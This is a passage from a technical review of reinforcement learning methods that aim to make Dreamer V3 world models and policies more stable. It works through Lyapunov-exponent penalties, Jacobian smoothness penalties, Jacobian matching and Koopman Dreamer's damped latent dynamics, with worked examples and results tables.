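A second design choice leaves more randomness in the prior. Hafner and colleagues disable the two divergence terms in the world model's loss whenever the divergence between posterior and prior falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). When the encoder is almost certain of z, a divergence of 1 nat means the prior gives that z a probability of only about 37 per cent. Below that limit, the two terms no longer sharpen the model's predictions, even in a deterministic environment. Part of the spread between imagined rollouts therefore comes from how the world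 model is built, and a policy can reduce it only by steering towards states where the predictions are sharper or where differences in z matter less.

Sharper predictions may simply mark states that the model has often seen. Young and Pugeault come close to this reading when they describe the agent as optimising "its confidence in future trajectories" together with expected reward. A model can be confident about behaviour that is not stable. For example, it may predict a familiar but fragile gait accurately for 15 steps and make only vague predictions about an unfamiliar gait that recovers well from disturbances, in which case the penalty would favour the fragile gait.

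Steering the policy towards familiar states could still be useful, because it has fewer prediction errors to exploit where the model is accurate. This might explain why the penalty raised the return on some tasks.

It is less clear that the spread of Dreamer V3's rollouts measures the model's uncertainty due to limited data. Researchers usually measure this uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same problem. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) notes that ensembles have worked well for models of a robot's own measured state, where they helped to curb the exploitation of model errors and promote caution. The paper examines the limitations of such estimates in latent models like Dreamer's. Young and Pugeault instead generate all three rollouts from a single model. That model can assign high probability to wrong predictions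 in states that are rare in its training data, and its rollouts would then agree with one another.

According to the paper, a related limitation is that the method assumes an accurate estimate of the local divergence, so it may work less well where the world model captures the dynamics poorly. If the model makes an unstable closed loop look stable, as in the one-variable example, the penalty is too weak to correct the instability.

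### The weight of the penalty and its gradient

Most stability penalties have a weight that sets how much return training may sacrifice for stability. In their 2024 paper, Young and Pugeault call the penalty an additional "weighted term", but their equation adds it without a coefficient, which amounts to a weight of 1. Their list of hyperparameters doesn't include a weight either, and they state that all other settings match the Dreamer V3 baseline. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess whether the original weight was 1.

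The effective strength of a fixed weight also varies between tasks, because the policy loss normalises the returns but not the penalty, which keeps the squared units of the predicted states. The same weight may be almost negligible in one task and dominate the loss in another. This might contribute to the uneven results across tasks, but the paper reports only one setting and does not test the effect of the weight.

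The abstract of Young's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos* (2026), describes the same kind of regularisation as introducing "a tuneable trade-off between task performance and predictability". This implies that the weight is adjustable and that some settings reduce return. The abstract gives no values.

The paper also does not specify how the penalty changes the policy's parameters. The variance depends on these parameters only through the sampled actions, and there are two standard ways to obtain a gradient from the variance.

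One option is to differentiate through the rollout. If the action is expressed as a mean plus a standard deviation times a random number, one can calculate how a small change in the mean or standard deviation alters the action, the next h and all later predictions. The discrete z interrupts this chain because a sampled category does not vary smoothly with its probability. When training the world model, Hafner and colleagues get around this with a straight-through gradient, an approximation that uses the sampled category for the prediction but treats it as the probabilities when calculating derivatives. The same method could be used for the penalty.

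This route brings back the product of Jacobians that made gradients explode in the experiments of Parmas and colleagues. Over 15 steps the problem should be moderate, because with an exponent of 0.1688 a gap grows about 13-fold and the variance about 160-fold. Over 50 steps, the variance would grow by a factor of more than 20 million.

The policy loss can also penalise the spread without differentiating through the world model, by using the likelihood-ratio gradient that Dreamer V3 already uses for the return. This would make actions less probable if they led to widely separated rollouts, but with only three rollouts the gradient estimate would be noisy. Adding the variance to the loss as a constant, without using either method, would leave the policy's gradient unchanged.

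The choice of gradient affects what the policy learns. A gradient through the rollout shows which response to a disturbance would have reduced its growth, while a likelihood-ratio gradient shows only that some sampled actions led to more spread than others. Young and Pugeault's experiments cannot distinguish between the two because they compare the penalised agent only with unpenalised agents.

### Effect on return and exponent

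Young and Pugeault trained Dreamer V3 with the penalty on the same seven tasks, for one million environment steps and with three seeds per task. They compared the resulting policies with the unpenalised ones they had already trained. The table gives their averages. The last column is the relative change in the exponent, calculated from those averages.

| Task | Return, no penalty | Return, penalty | Exponent, no penalty | Exponent, penalty | Change in exponent |
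|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 869.5 | 880.5 | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | turns negative |
| Cartpole Balance | 978.6 | 970.5 | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | −7% |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781.4 | 866.4 | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | +58% |
| Walker Stand | 973.0 | 961.6 | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | −61% |
| Walker Walk | 948.6 | 950.7 | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | −13% |
| Walker Run | 646.3 | 698.4 | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | −18% |
| Cheetah Run | 737.7 | 675.2 | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | −16% |

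The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks and rose on Cartpole Swingup. It became negative only on Pointmass, where nearby trajectories now converge. The other six exponents remain above 0.010, the threshold for a smooth return in the theorem of Wang and colleagues.

The return rose on four tasks and fell on three. The largest loss was on Cheetah Run, at about 8 per cent, and the largest gain on Cartpole Swingup, at about 11 per cent. Averaged over the tasks, the return went up slightly, from 848 to 858. So there is no sign of a general cost in return at this setting, although individual tasks may well have one. (The first version of the paper, which Young and Pugeault posted in October 2024, gives a return of 719.7 for the penalised agent on Walker Run. The revision a month later gives 698.4 and leaves the other entries unchanged.)

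The growth-time rule from the first section gives ln(10,000)/λ steps for a gap to grow 10,000-fold, from 0.0001 to 1. The penalty lengthens this time from about 55 steps to 141 on Walker Stand, which is still a small part of a 1,000-step episode. The time rises from 57 steps to 66 on Walker Walk and from 68 to 83 on Walker Run, but falls from about 620 to 390 on Cartpole Swingup. In most of these tasks, the penalty delays the divergence without preventing it, and Young and Pugeault conclude that most of the closed loops remain chaotic.

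The paper does not report the exponent of the rewards for the penalised policies, or the sum of the exponents, which its own definition of chaos requires. The missing reward exponent matters more in practice, because a lower state exponent does not guarantee that very bad episodes become rarer. The paper also does not repeat its test of single initial perturbations with the penalised agent.

The table gives no confidence intervals, and with only three seeds, chance could strongly affect the results. *GIFT*, a later paper by Young and Pugeault that also used three seeds, gives a rough idea of how much. For SAC on Walker Stand, the exponent was 0.0433 with a 95 per cent interval of ±0.0318, or ±73 per cent of the average. The interval was ±26 per cent on Walker Walk and ±42 per cent on Walker Run. These figures come from another algorithm and another version of the simulator, so they do not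 apply directly to Dreamer V3, but its changes of 7 to 18 per cent on four of the tasks are small by comparison. The reduction on Walker Stand and the change of sign on Pointmass look more substantial.

The direction of the changes is itself some evidence of an effect. If the penalty had no effect and each exponent were equally likely to rise or fall, at least six of seven would fall in about one in 16 experiments. However, the three Walker tasks share the same robot, so their results may not be independent.

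The rise on Cartpole Swingup could be chance. It is also consistent with the one-variable calculation, because a slight reduction in noise can offset a higher exponent when gaps grow this slowly. The improved return may also explain the rise. The task rewards the agent for swinging the pole from its stable hanging position to an unstable upright one, so a policy that does this more reliably spends more time where disturbances grow unless the policy corrects them. Results for each seed would help separate these explanations.

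No independent group appears to have published a replication. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault cite the penalty among earlier methods they consider limited in scope, and instead use a stabilising reward that does not require a world model.

### Performance with noisy observations

The main evidence that the penalty makes the agent more robust is a test with noisy observations. Young and Pugeault trained every policy without noise, then added Gaussian noise to each observation at each step, with a standard deviation σ between 0 and 1. They ran 80 episodes per seed, or 240 for each combination of policy and task. The test covered six of the seven tasks, leaving out Pointmass, the only one on which the exponent had become negative.

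The penalised agent performed significantly better than ordinary Dreamer V3 on Cartpole Balance, Cartpole Swingup, Walker Walk and Walker Run. On Walker Stand and Cheetah Run, the two performed similarly.

The changes in return under noise do not match the changes in the exponent. If the penalty worked by lowering the exponent, one would expect the largest gains where the exponent fell most. Of these six tasks, Walker Stand had by far the largest reduction in the exponent, but its return under noise did not clearly improve. Return under noise did improve on Cartpole Swingup, where the exponent rose by more than half, and on Cartpole Balance, where it fell by only 7 per cent.

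Some of the gains under noise may not reflect better noise tolerance. On Cartpole Swingup and Walker Run, the penalised policies already earned 85 and 52 points more without noise, and part of that advantage could persist when noise is added. Cartpole Balance and Walker Walk are better tests because their returns without noise differ by less than ten points. The improvements on these two tasks suggest a real gain in noise tolerance, but the tasks also had two of the smallest changes in the exponent.

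The exponent and the noise test also involve disturbances of very different sizes. The exponent describes gaps that remain tiny, and Young and Pugeault measured it with perturbations of 0.0001. In the noise test, σ reached 1. For a joint angle, even a σ of 0.5 radians means a typical error of about 29 degrees, 5,000 times the perturbation used for the exponent. Noise this strong can put a policy in situations it never encountered in training, where the growth of infinitesimal gaps around its usual path is a poor guide to its behaviour.

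Even with weak noise, a lower exponent does not necessarily help. Observation noise does not push the robot directly. It changes the policy's action, and the action then moves the robot. A policy that reacts strongly to every observation may correct real disturbances quickly, but it also reacts strongly to errors in the observations. The one-variable system makes this visible. With observation noise n, it becomes

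x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − k(x(t) + n(t)).

For k = 0.2, the closed loop multiplies gaps by 0.9 at each step, and the exponent is about −0.11. The noise keeps x moving around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.46σ. For k = 0.6, gaps halve at each step and the exponent is about −0.69, but the standard deviation of x rises to about 0.69σ. The second policy recovers from a push much faster but does worse with a noisy sensor.

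On Walker Stand, the penalty made the agent's movement more consistent but left its return about the same. Young and Pugeault plotted trajectories under noise with σ = 0.5, and those of the penalised agent stayed closer together than those of ordinary Dreamer V3. Many different postures may count as standing, so the ordinary agent can drift between them without losing reward. Where predictable movement is valuable in itself, for example in a robot that works near people, the penalty may be worth having even if it doesn't increase the return.

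The better returns under noise may have a cause other than the exponent. The penalty could have made the policies react less to changes in the latent state, which would protect against noisy observations as a small k does. It could also have kept the agents in regions that the world model predicts well. A test could distinguish these explanations by measuring the policy's response to altered observations separately from how fast gaps grow in the environment.

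Young and Pugeault also claim that the penalty makes policies more resilient to adversarial attacks, which are perturbations chosen to do as much harm as possible, but they did not test the penalised policies against such attacks.

An agent that tolerates Gaussian noise can still fail against much smaller perturbations chosen by an attacker. In a system with 18 state variables, a random perturbation puts on average only one eighteenth of its squared length into the most harmful direction. An attacker can put all of it there, so a perturbation of the same length pushes about four times as far in that direction. Random errors at successive steps also partly cancel, so their combined effect over 100 steps may be about ten times that of a single error, while an attacker who pushes the same way each time could reach 100 times.

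## A smoothness penalty on Dreamer V3's latent states

In May 2026, Sonigra and Kumar published gradient-penalised latent dynamics (GPLD). Unlike Young and Pugeault's penalty, GPLD adds a term to the world model's loss. The term is large when a small change in the model's input causes a large change in z, the stochastic part of the latent state. GPLD does not change the policy loss, so it can affect the policy only through the latent states the policy receives and the imagined rollouts it trains on.

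Sonigra and Kumar expect the penalty to reduce the amount of training data needed, because a robot in two nearly identical postures usually responds to an action in nearly the same way. A model that assumes this can apply what it learned in one posture to similar ones.

### From neighbouring states to a Jacobian norm

Sonigra and Kumar begin with a problem that has finitely many states, each with a position in space, so that some states are neighbours. The agent estimates P(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The standard estimate is the observed frequency, which is unreliable for states that the agent has rarely visited. They therefore add a penalty for every pair of neighbours s and k:

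λ · Σ_s′ [ (P(s′ | k, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) / distance(k, s) ]²

For example, suppose states A and B are one unit apart and an action moves the agent either left or right. From A, the agent went left in 60 of 100 attempts. From B, it went left in both of its two attempts. With λ = 1, and counting the pair once from each side, the penalty changes the estimated probability of going left from 0.60 to about 0.605 for A and from 1.00 to about 0.89 for B. The estimate for B changes much more because the agent has explored B so little. As visits to B accumulate, the data outweigh the penalty.

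A neural network takes continuous inputs, so it has no fixed set of neighbours. For a tiny displacement in direction u, the quotient in the penalty becomes Ju, the Jacobian applied to that direction, as in the first section. If all directions are equally likely, the average of its squared length is

‖J‖²_F / d

where d is the number of inputs. ‖J‖²_F, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all the entries of J.

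Like the Lipschitz constant, this norm predicts long-run growth poorly. The matrix with rows (0.8, 5) and (0, 0.8) from the first section has a squared norm of about 26, although every gap eventually shrinks under it. The matrix with rows (1.1, 0) and (0, 0) has a squared norm of only 1.21, but a gap in its first variable grows forever.

### The penalty on the posterior

GPLD applies the squared norm to Dreamer V3's posterior, the distribution over z that the model computes from h, the deterministic part of the latent state, and e, the encoder's output for the current observation. In the version that Sonigra and Kumar trained, z has 32 variables with 16 possible values each. The posterior is therefore a table with 32 rows of 16 probabilities, and the penalty is the average over the rows:

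R = (1/32) · Σᵢ ‖Jᵢ‖²_F

Here Jᵢ contains the derivatives of row i with respect to every entry of h and e.

The derivation does not quite fit this choice, because it concerns transitions from one state to the next, while the posterior infers z from an observation that has already arrived. Imagined rollouts use the recurrent network and the prior, and GPLD penalises neither of them directly. Sonigra and Kumar argue that the penalty still affects the prior, because the world model's loss trains the prior to match the posterior.

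Training may also lower the penalty without making the model smoother. If the encoder's output e doubled and the corresponding weights in the next layer halved, z would depend on the observation in the same way. The derivatives with respect to e would halve, and their contribution to the penalty would fall to a quarter of its previous value. Normalisation layers inside the networks can limit such rescaling, but Sonigra and Kumar do not discuss it.

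#### Random probes

Computing the full Jacobian would be expensive. The vector h has 2,048 entries in this model, so the 512 probabilities in the table have more than a million derivatives with respect to h alone, for every state. Sonigra and Kumar use Hutchinson's estimator, which replaces the full matrix with random probes. For each row, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws 16 random signs, each +1 or −1.
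2. It multiplies the row's 16 probabilities by these signs and adds them up.
3. It differentiates the resulting number with respect to h and e.
4. It squares the length of this gradient.

The result, averaged over all possible signs, equals ‖Jᵢ‖²_F exactly, because the products of different probabilities' derivatives cancel. For example, a row with two probabilities and one input, with derivatives 2 and −2, has a squared norm of 8. Equal signs give a gradient of 0 and opposite signs give 4 or −4, so the squared lengths are 0 and 16, which average to 8.

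A single probe can be far off, as in this example, but each training update averages over 32 rows and, by default, half of the 1,024 states in the batch. The method needs one derivative calculation per row instead of one for each of the row's 16 probabilities.

#### A decaying weight

The weight of the penalty falls during training. After T updates it is

λ_T = max( 0.5 / √(1 + T/1000), 0.001 ).

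The penalty's weight halves after 3,000 updates and reaches a tenth of its initial value after 99,000. This schedule is based on the finite problem, where smoothing helps most when data are scarce, and the data outweigh a fixed penalty as observations accumulate. Dreamer V3 averages its loss over batches of a constant size, so the weight has to fall to have a similar effect.

With these settings, a run of one million environment steps has at most about 500,000 updates, so the weight stays at or above 0.022. It would reach the minimum of 0.001 only after about 250 million updates, so the minimum has no effect on the experiments.

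### Returns on 18 control tasks

Sonigra and Kumar compared Dreamer V3 with and without GPLD on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The agents received proprioceptive observations, such as joint angles and speeds. Both versions used the same settings except for the penalty, including a 12-million-parameter model and imagined rollouts of 25 steps. Sonigra and Kumar generally ran five seeds per task and did not tune GPLD for individual tasks. The table gives the average return after one million environment steps, with the standard deviation across seeds.

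| Task | Dreamer V3 | With GPLD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup | 238.1 ± 15.5 | 304.6 ± 15.4 | +27.9% |
| Acrobot Swingup Sparse | 99.7 ± 18.0 | 135.6 ± 58.4 | +36.0% |
| Cartpole Balance | 990.0 ± 6.6 | 997.1 ± 0.0 | +0.7% |
| Cartpole Balance Sparse | 999.9 ± 0.1 | 1000.0 ± 0.0 | +0.0% |
| Cartpole Swingup | 860.3 ± 0.6 | 870.3 ± 4.1 | +1.2% |
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse | 729.3 ± 57.1 | 816.2 ± 29.2 | +11.9% |
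| Cheetah Run | 672.6 ± 15.3 | 762.8 ± 39.0 | +13.4% |
| Finger Spin | 598.2 ± 79.4 | 735.2 ± 97.3 | +22.9% |
| Finger Turn Easy | 941.4 ± 8.6 | 903.2 ± 39.6 | −4.1% |
| Finger Turn Hard | 853.0 ± 75.8 | 882.5 ± 55.1 | +3.5% |
| Hopper Hop | 81.8 ± 79.0 | 197.4 ± 41.7 | +141.4% |
| Hopper Stand | 683.6 ± 156.0 | 730.5 ± 125.0 | +6.9% |
| Pendulum Swingup | 760.7 ± 121.3 | 821.2 ± 18.4 | +8.0% |
| Reacher Easy | 947.1 ± 28.5 | 968.1 ± 8.6 | +2.2% |
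| Reacher Hard | 943.9 ± 30.5 | 947.9 ± 23.9 | +0.4% |
| Walker Run | 458.5 ± 122.8 | 627.1 ± 77.2 | +36.8% |
| Walker Stand | 942.8 ± 16.1 | 957.8 ± 8.5 | +1.6% |
| Walker Walk | 878.3 ± 86.9 | 946.2 ± 12.7 | +7.7% |

The mean relative gain is 17.7 per cent, but it falls to about 10 per cent without Hopper Hop, where the return more than doubled from a very low base. The median gain is about 7 per cent. The average return over all tasks also rose by about 7 per cent, from 704 to 756. Sonigra and Kumar give a mean gain of 34.6 per cent for six harder tasks with the hopper, walker and cheetah, which falls to about 13 per cent without Hopper Hop.

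Only Finger Turn Easy got worse. Ordinary Dreamer V3 was already close to the maximum of 1,000 on several of the other tasks, so they had little room for improvement. The gains on Acrobot Swingup and Cheetah Run are large compared with the spread between seeds, but Hopper Stand gained only 47 points, with standard deviations above 120.

The 18 tasks exclude Quadruped Walk and Quadruped Run, which use a four-legged robot. Sonigra and Kumar ran these two tasks for four million steps because learning was noisy for both agents early in training. The agent with GPLD reached high returns earlier and performed better late in training. Sonigra and Kumar reported these tasks separately because the benefit became clear only after the first million steps. The average gain at one million steps therefore leaves out two tasks on which GPLD had no clear advantage by then.

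The overall gain was smaller when the observations were camera images. GPLD helped late in training on Walker Run and Quadruped Run, but it slowed early learning on Hopper Hop. Sonigra and Kumar suspected that the penalty's effect was hidden because the agent also had to learn to interpret images. To check this, they started both agents with an encoder and decoder from an earlier Dreamer V3 run, which continued to train. GPLD then did better on both tasks tested, Hopper Hop and Quadruped Walk. This fits their explanation, although they present the test only as a diagnostic.

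Applying the smoothness penalty only to the posterior worked as well as or better than applying it only to the prior or to both. A strong penalty throughout training did worse than one with a decaying weight, which suggests that smoothing eventually prevents the model from fitting the data. Applying the penalty to a larger share of each batch did not consistently help.

#### Runtime

Ordinary Dreamer V3 took about two hours per seed for 500,000 environment steps. With the default settings, GPLD took 1.51 times as long. Sonigra and Kumar consider this figure too high, because a run with half the initial weight took only 1.23 times as long, even though the weight does not change the amount of computation. They estimate that GPLD typically takes 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as the baseline, and attribute the rest of the slowdown to variation in the computing environment.

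Their other timings support this. The ratio was 1.11 when they penalised a quarter of each batch and 1.46 when they penalised three quarters. The midpoint, about 1.29, is a reasonable estimate for the default of one half.

The extra time matters little if environment steps are slow to collect, as on a physical robot. In a fast simulator, a fairer comparison would be a baseline that used the same time for more steps or more training updates, but Sonigra and Kumar do not report one.

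### Sensitivity inside the model

To check that the penalty had the intended effect, Sonigra and Kumar perturbed the inputs of trained models on Walker Walk and Hopper Stand. They changed e for the posterior and h for the prior, by 0.1 to 10 per cent of the input's average length. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of z before and after the change and divided it by the size of the change. The posterior was less sensitive with GPLD. In several cases the prior was too, although GPLD does not penalise it directly.

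The measure has weaknesses. The divergence grows with the square of a change's size when the change is small, so the largest perturbations dominate the average. The measure would also improve if the encoder merely scaled up its output, for the same reason that the penalty would fall.

The test covers only a single step inside the model. Sonigra and Kumar did not measure the return under noisy observations or the largest Lyapunov exponent of the closed loop. They also did not report how far imagined rollouts drifted from real trajectories, so it is unclear whether better predictions caused the higher returns.

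A smoother posterior could reduce the effect of observation noise, because a small sensor error would change z less. But the policy trains on these latent states and can adapt to them. Suppose that the policy in the one-variable system from the first section receives a latent value y instead of the state x. With y = x and the policy u = −0.15y, the closed loop multiplies gaps by 0.95. If smoothing reduces y to 0.5x, the same policy multiplies gaps by 1.025, so they grow. A newly trained policy could double its response to y and restore the factor of 0.95, but this would also restore its original sensitivity to noise in the observation of x. GPLD could therefore lower the exponent, raise it or leave it unchanged.

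Fang, Du and colleagues (2025) tested a related penalty under perturbation in *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*. They added the unsquared Frobenius norm of the dynamics model's Jacobian, weighted by 0.01, to the loss of a Dreamer-type world model that learns from images. Without perturbation, the penalised and unpenalised agents both had returns of about 967 on a walker task. With strong noise over the whole image, the penalised agent's return was 619 and the unpenalised agent's was 333. Reducing gravity from 9.8 to 2 gave returns of 679 and 381, respectively.

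The results for a four-legged robot were less consistent. The penalty helped in every test with altered images, but when gravity was set to 6, the return was 753 with the penalty and 875 without it. All these figures are averages of five trials.

Fang and colleagues also derived a bound on how far an error in the initial latent state can spread through an imagined rollout, based on the size of the error, the Jacobian norms and the length of the rollout. When they doubled the horizon on the walker task to 100 steps, an agent with a penalty weight of 0.05 scored 936 after 200,000 training steps, compared with 571 without the penalty. After 280,000 steps the scores were 911 with the penalty and 887 without it, so the penalty mainly made learning faster.

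These experiments make it plausible that GPLD would help against noisy observations but do not establish it, because Fang and colleagues penalised the dynamics model, while GPLD penalises the posterior. They also did not report Lyapunov exponents.

### Contacts and unstable systems

GPLD assumes that nearby states behave alike, but they may not when a foot strikes the ground. A foot one millimetre above the floor keeps moving, while a foot that touches it stops almost at once.

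Suppose one of the posterior's probabilities must rise from 0 to 1 at contact and does so linearly over a range of inputs of width w. Its squared slope is 1/w² within that range, so if the sampled inputs are spread evenly, the penalty is proportional to 1/w. Training therefore favours a gradual change, so the latent state partly indicates contact before the foot has landed.

In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) studied the underlying problem by simulating a cube thrown onto a floor in MuJoCo, the simulator that the Control Suite uses. They trained neural networks to predict the cube's motion at three levels of contact stiffness. Networks trained on 5,000 trajectories with the stiffest contacts made worse long-term predictions than networks trained on 50 with the softest. The best settings included weight decay, another penalty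 that favours smooth functions, for the two softer systems but not for the stiffest.

GPLD had no obvious trouble with contacts, since the hopper and the walker both strike the ground and had some of the largest gains. This may be partly because simulated contacts are soft. In experiments by Parmar and colleagues, a cube sank 12 millimetres into the floor, more than a tenth of its width, at a stiffness comparable to MuJoCo's default. Real robots and floors are much stiffer, so the gains may not carry over to them. Sonigra and Kumar consider GPLD less suitable where discontinuities dominate the dynamics.

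An alternative to smoothing the model is to divide it into several networks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic World Model*, argue that a single network averages over situations such as a foot in the air and a foot on the ground. Their model, PRISM-WM, combines the predictions of four smaller networks, and another network sets their weights according to the current state and action. On 30 Control Suite tasks, its mean normalised score was 0.531, against 0.430 for TD-MPC2 with its usual single network. Moving humanoid controllers from a simulator with soft contacts to one with stiff contacts reduced the return by 48 per cent with a single network, 40 per cent with an ordinary mixture of networks and 12 per cent with PRISM-WM. Most of the improvement therefore came from an additional constraint that makes the four networks' outputs perpendicular to one another, rather than from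 dividing the model.

Shrinking the Jacobian can also hide instability. Suppose a model must learn a in x(t+1) = ax(t), where the true value is 1.1. If the penalty on a² has a weight of 0.1 times the average of x², the estimate is 1.1/1.1 = 1.0, so gaps appear not to grow. With a weight of 0.16 times that average, the estimate is about 0.95, the same wrong value that made the passive policy look stable in the first section.

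GPLD is less direct than this example. It penalises neither the recurrent network nor the prior, so the latent dynamics can still expand. The penalty's weight also falls during training. The model may still underestimate instability early on, when the penalty is strongest and the policy starts to learn from the model.

### Matching the real system's Jacobian

In the one-variable example, penalising (a − 1.1)² instead of a² removes the bias, so the best estimate is 1.1 for any weight. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (Janvier, Salomon and Meunier, 2026) applies this idea to neural networks that predict how fast a system's state is changing. A numerical solver turns the network's output into a trajectory. The loss penalises the difference between the network's Jacobian and the real system's.

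If the Jacobians of the network and the real system differ by at most ε in every state, their Lipschitz constants also differ by at most ε. The network can then be as sensitive as the real system but not much more so. In practice, training can enforce the Jacobian bound only near the trajectories in the data.

If the real equations are known, the method compares derivatives in ten random directions, using the same kind of estimator as GPLD. In one experiment, Janvier and colleagues trained networks on two-step stretches of an orbit and then had them predict 10,000 steps. Without the penalty, the average squared error grew to about 5 × 10¹⁵. With it, the error was 0.010, compared with 0.017 for a network trained on five-step stretches without a penalty.

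Results from a chaotic system show more clearly why matching the true Jacobian helps. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained networks on the Lorenz equations, which have one positive, one zero and one strongly negative Lyapunov exponent. A network trained only to predict the next state estimated the positive exponent fairly well but got the negative one badly wrong, with a total error over the three exponents of about 9.7. Also training it to match the true Jacobian reduced this error to about 0.012, and two other network types improved similarly. Matching reproduced both the stretching and the shrinking of the real system, whereas a penalty on the size of the Jacobian pushes the model towards less stretching whether or not the real system stretches.

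The main obstacle is that matching needs the true Jacobian. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) notes that standard matching requires it along the training trajectories, and that the paper's own variant also requires it along trajectories that start from perturbed states. A reinforcement learning agent usually has only observations, actions and rewards.

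Janvier and colleagues also propose a version of the penalty for systems whose equations are unknown. It estimates the derivatives from successive points on a trajectory, so at each point it constrains the model only in the direction the system is moving, and a small error in another direction could still grow at the wrong rate. In the orbit experiment this version reduced the error only to 264, and for a rotating rigid body it kept the error low but sometimes produced trajectories that collapsed. It did better than the exact version on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic model of a flame front, with an error of 3.6 against 850,000. They attribute this to the difficulty of setting the exact penalty's weight when the true Jacobian is very large. The best weights in their experiments ranged from 5 × 10⁻¹³ to 0.01, while GPLD used the same initial weight on every task.

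None of these experiments includes a policy that chooses actions. Dreamer V3 poses a further difficulty because it learns its own latent state during training. The environment's equations describe positions and speeds, so even a complete simulator does not directly give a Jacobian for the latent dynamics to match.

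## Limiting growth in the latent dynamics: Koopman Dreamer

GPLD, the smoothness penalty from the previous section, does not stop Dreamer V3's recurrent network from amplifying small differences. *Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces that network with an update whose main part cannot amplify them. The limit follows from the form of the update, so it holds throughout training and needs no penalty weight. The designer must instead choose a permitted range of decay rates.

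### Rotation and scaling

The name refers to an idea that Bernard Koopman published in 1931: a nonlinear system becomes linear if one describes it by enough suitable quantities. Take the system

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t), y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + x(t)².

The squared term makes the system nonlinear. But if we also track w = x², then w(t+1) = 0.81w(t) and y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + w(t), and all three equations are linear. Most systems would need infinitely many such extra quantities, so a neural network can only approximate this linear form.

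In Koopman Dreamer, h, the deterministic part of the latent state, plays the role of these quantities. On the Control Suite, h has 2,048 entries, which the model treats as 1,024 pairs. At each step, it rotates each pair by an angle θ and multiplies its length by a radius r. The matrix for one pair has the rows

(r cos θ, −r sin θ) and (r sin θ, r cos θ).

Every pair has its own learned angle and radius. A pair with θ = 0 simply fades, while a pair that turns by 18 degrees per step completes a cycle every 20 steps, which suits a repetitive movement such as walking. Training cannot push a radius out of its range, because the model computes it as

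r = r_min + (r_max − r_min) · σ(α),

where α is the trainable number and σ is a function whose values lie between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues set the range to 0.85–0.95 on the Control Suite and 0.75–0.95 in a drone simulation.

The full update has three more terms:

h(t+1) = clip( A·h(t) + B·a(t) + G(h(t), a(t)) + C·z(t) )

A contains all the rotation-and-scaling blocks. B·a is the part of the action's effect that is the same in every state. The bilinear term G lets the effect depend on the state, as when the same push moves a raised leg but not one that carries the robot's weight. C·z adds the stochastic part of the latent state, which includes information from the latest observation when there is one. The clip function squeezes each entry smoothly into a fixed interval.

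The limit on the radii applies only to A, and Li and colleagues state that it does not prove that the full controlled system is stable. Clipping keeps the values finite, but gaps between trajectories could still grow within the clipping interval, as they do in a bounded chaotic system.

The other terms also have to represent whatever A cannot. A allows a factor of at most 0.95, while the one-variable system from the first section needs 1.1. The model can make up the difference through z, because the prior computes z from h and the next update feeds z back into h. This feedback allows Koopman Dreamer to learn an unstable environment, but it also means that the model's own latent dynamics can be unstable.

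Li and colleagues also changed the training losses. Dreamer V3 trains its prior to predict one step ahead. Koopman Dreamer is also trained to predict up to 63 steps ahead, using two kinds of loss. The first compares the predicted h with a target h that includes information from the real observations. Slowly changing weights, called a teacher, produce the target so that it does not shift too quickly during training. The second loss decodes the predicted latent states and compares them with the real observations. Both losses could reduce drift in imagined rollouts without any limit on the radii, so an improvement over Dreamer V3 does not by itself show that the limit works.

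### How one-step errors accumulate

To bound the drift, Li and colleagues compare an imagined rollout with a reference trajectory under the same actions. Let d be the distance between the two values of h. In one step:

- the action term B·a is the same for both and cancels;
- A multiplies the gap by at most its spectral radius, which is the largest of the radii;
- G adds at most L·d, where L is its Lipschitz constant with respect to h;
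- differences in z and the model's own one-step error together add at most e;
- clip never widens a gap, because its slope is at most 1.

This gives

d(t+1) ≤ k·d(t) + e, with k = spectral radius + L,

and after H steps

d(H) ≤ kᴴ·d(0) + e·(1 + k + k² + … + kᴴ⁻¹).

If k is below 1, the sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − k), so the accumulated error stays below e/(1 − k). This bound is 20e for k = 0.95 and 6.7e for k = 0.85.

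The damping that limits errors also erases memory. Suppose a robot sees at the start which of two targets it has to reach, and the model stores this in one pair of entries in h. If nothing refreshes the pair, after 15 steps it shrinks to 46 per cent of its original length at a radius of 0.95 and to 9 per cent at 0.85. The table compares the two effects, assuming that L and the initial gap are both zero.

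| Radius | Largest error after 15 steps | After 64 steps | In the long run | Memory left after 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6.1e | 6.7e | 6.7e | 9% |
| 0.95 | 10.7e | 19.2e | 20e | 46% |
| 1.00 | 15e | 64e | no limit | 100% |
| 1.05 | 21.6e | 434e | no limit | over 100% |

Over the 15 steps of a Dreamer rollout, lowering the radius from 1 to 0.95 reduces the bound by only 28 per cent and loses more than half of the memory. Over 64 steps, it reduces the bound by 70 per cent. The limit therefore helps more on rollouts longer than those used to train the policy. The model can also assign different radii to different pairs and use the ones that fade slowly to store information it needs to retain.

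Strong damping can also hide instability, just as shrinking the Jacobian can. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026) measured the Jacobians of several networks that predict physical systems. The Jacobians of one network, an LSTM (a common type of recurrent network), had a median spectral radius below 1. According to the study, such a model can mispredict chaotic systems.

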